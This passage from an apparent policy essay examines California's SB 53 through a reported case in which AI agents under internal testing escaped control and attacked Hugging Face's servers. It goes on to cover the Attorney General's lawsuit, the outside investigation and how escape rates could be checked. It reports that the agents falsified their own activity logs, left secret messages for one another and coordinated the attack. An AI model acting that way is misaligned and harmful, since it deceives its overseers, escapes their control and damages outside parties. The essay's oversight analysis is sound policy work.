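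OpenAI did not have to report the incident to the state. At a legislative hearing on August 10, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED. Mission Local reports that dangerously deceptive behavior also counts, but only outside an evaluation. This exception is relevant because investigators found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs.

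Excluding tests from reporting makes sense because developers provoke bad behavior on purpose, and reporting every instance would give the state more reports than it could handle. But the exclusion should apply only within the test. Once an agent reaches another company's servers, the state has as much reason to know as it would if a customer had been using the model.

The public would not have learned of the attack through SB 53 even if the law had applied, because the reports are confidential. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary that leaves out trade secrets and anything that could endanger security. Until then, outsiders cannot count the reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

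### The state's lawsuit

The most informative number about these incidents came from an investigation by California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta. He subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered the subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

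The caption of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* that the state wants civil penalties and a court order changing how OpenAI does business. The unfair competition law bans "unlawful" practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could still use an SB 53 violation in its case.

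Publication may still help the state. One of its main arguments is that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. That argument would be harder to make against a company that had said nothing. SB 53 requires large developers to make statements of this kind, which enforcers can compare with what the companies did.

The EU's record is much shorter. The European Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, and it is unclear whether the AI Office has used them against a developer since.

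### When outsiders were invited in

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack, though no American law required it to. The investigators came from the nonprofits METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

The two organizations reported in late August. METR found that the agents had left secret messages for each other. About 1,200 agents found the messages, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local. But OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and repaired the failure. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the researchers did a good job but their report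 hardly dealt with OpenAI's organizational failures.

A company that invites reviewers can choose the questions they answer. The consultants who found the errors in PATTERN also worked for the department whose tool it was, the Justice Department, but the First Step Act set the subjects of their review and required the department to publish it.

### What a reviewer can check

Dana's lawyer can add up her points in a minute. An AI model contains billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody could read them and tell how the model will behave. Some companies do publish these numbers, which lets outsiders run tests, but a test covers only the situations the tester thought of.

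The safety framework is the closest equivalent of a published point table. It describes what the company intends to do, as the scientific article on OxRec described what the software was supposed to calculate. The Dutch formula was correct but the software was wrong, and only people who examined the software found out. Likewise, a company can promise constant oversight of its tests and still miss signs that its agents have escaped, as California alleges OpenAI did. The useful records are therefore internal ones, such as logs, test results and lists of incidents, and SB 53 makes almost none of them public.

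Harms from the most capable AI models are also harder to count. PATTERN's reviewers could follow more than 150,000 people and see who was arrested. Nobody can do that with a catastrophe that has never happened, and waiting for enough catastrophes to calculate a rate would mean failing to prevent them.

Reviewers can count near misses instead. Suppose a developer states that an agent breaks out of its test environment in at most 1 run in 10,000. A reviewer examines 10,000 runs and finds no breakout. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of such a clean record would be

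(1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

so the reviewer has learned little. With 30,000 clean runs, that chance falls to about 5%, and the claim starts to look believable. A company that trains models on millions of tasks has enough runs for this, which is one respect in which AI is easier to test than a county's pretrial tool.

The count is only as good as the records, though. OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control would be a rate of about 1 in 1,250 if they came from 100,000 runs and about 1 in a million if they came from 100 million, but the complaint's introduction does not give the number of runs. The 80 also include only the incidents OpenAI knows about, and the complaint alleges "alarming gaps" in its monitoring. Results for one model may not hold for its successor a few months later, whereas the PSA has kept the same nine factors for years.

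### Who can force a change

Loomis, Flores and Ewert each had a risk score to challenge and a lawyer, but Flores still needed almost three years to get an order for the COMPAS models. Most people who face a risk from an AI company's experiments have no injury yet, and so nothing to sue over, though Hugging Face is an exception. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Hugging Face case fits that prediction fairly well, except that Hugging Face, the victim, raised the alarm first.

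An attorney general has advantages over a prisoner, including subpoena power, a staff and not having to serve a sentence during a long case. Bonta filed his suit about four months after the attack.

Public agencies are also easier to get information from than companies. ProPublica got its COMPAS data through an ordinary records request, which does not work on a private developer. AI developers are in a position more like Northpointe's, but they have an additional reason for secrecy. Publishing a method for evading a monitor could help someone evade it, whereas a point table does little damage when published. Some of the most important findings will therefore have to stay confidential, and the public will depend on reviewers to read them and report honestly on what they mean.

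In other ways transparency should work better for AI models. Only a few companies cross the revenue and computing thresholds, so a few skilled teams could review them all. In Idaho, by contrast, perhaps 33 counties each chose their own pretrial tool, and no inspection of any of these tools is known. METR and Redwood also have technical skills that a public defender's office usually lacks. Insiders speak up too. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, although legislators removed contractors from its protections.

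The largest advantage of transparency laws for AI models is that, once someone finds a fault, the fix doesn't depend on persuading a judge. A corrected pretrial score helps a defendant only if the judge pays attention to it, and judges in Pennsylvania hardly looked at risk scores. An AI developer that starts to monitor its training runs more closely can apply the change to all of them at once. The weak point is finding the fault, because the company that has to make the change also decides whether outsiders get to look.

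### A first step or a substitute?

Supporters of SB 53 say governments need evidence before they can write good rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call the law "a critical first step" in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in the wrong policy, but that waiting leaves people exposed. They therefore think the state should make companies disclose their practices and build up its ability to check them. They do not consider the law sufficient, and they want more testing capacity and enough information on serious incidents to reach the government. Several people who worked on the report have since joined organizations with a stake in its subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

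The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill. Brookings similarly describes SB 53 as a way to create the information that later policy will need. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED that SB 53 is still strong and that the work isn't finished.

The case against SB 53 starts with the vetoed bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. SB 53 requires neither, and it was weakened further before it passed. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made risk assessments of models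 in internal use confidential. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models in internal tests.

Calvin told Mission Local that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and to duties to prevent such incidents. Wiener believes the stricter bill would have covered the July attack. Neither can show that an audit would have prevented the attack, since the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw. But an auditor might well have asked why nobody followed up on the warning signs in May.

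Some evidence suggests that disclosure rules can displace stronger ones. When Mission Local asked about the veto after the attack, Newsom's spokesperson pointed to SB 53. New York's legislators passed maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the cut as bringing the penalties closer to SB 53's, so in that respect California's law weakened a stricter one. Americans for Responsible Innovation fears a similar result nationally if Congress adopts SB 53 as the federal standard.

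AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law on safety frameworks and incident reports. There might have been fewer such laws without California's example. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but since the attack they have called for a stronger SB 53.

A law can also become a paperwork exercise without anyone weakening it. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which favors a limited law, warns that developers must file summaries of internal risks every quarter even if nothing has changed. It says these filings could hide real risks unless the Office of Emergency Services analyzes them. California's pretrial law has a similar risk, because a county can comply by posting a validation study without changing anything.
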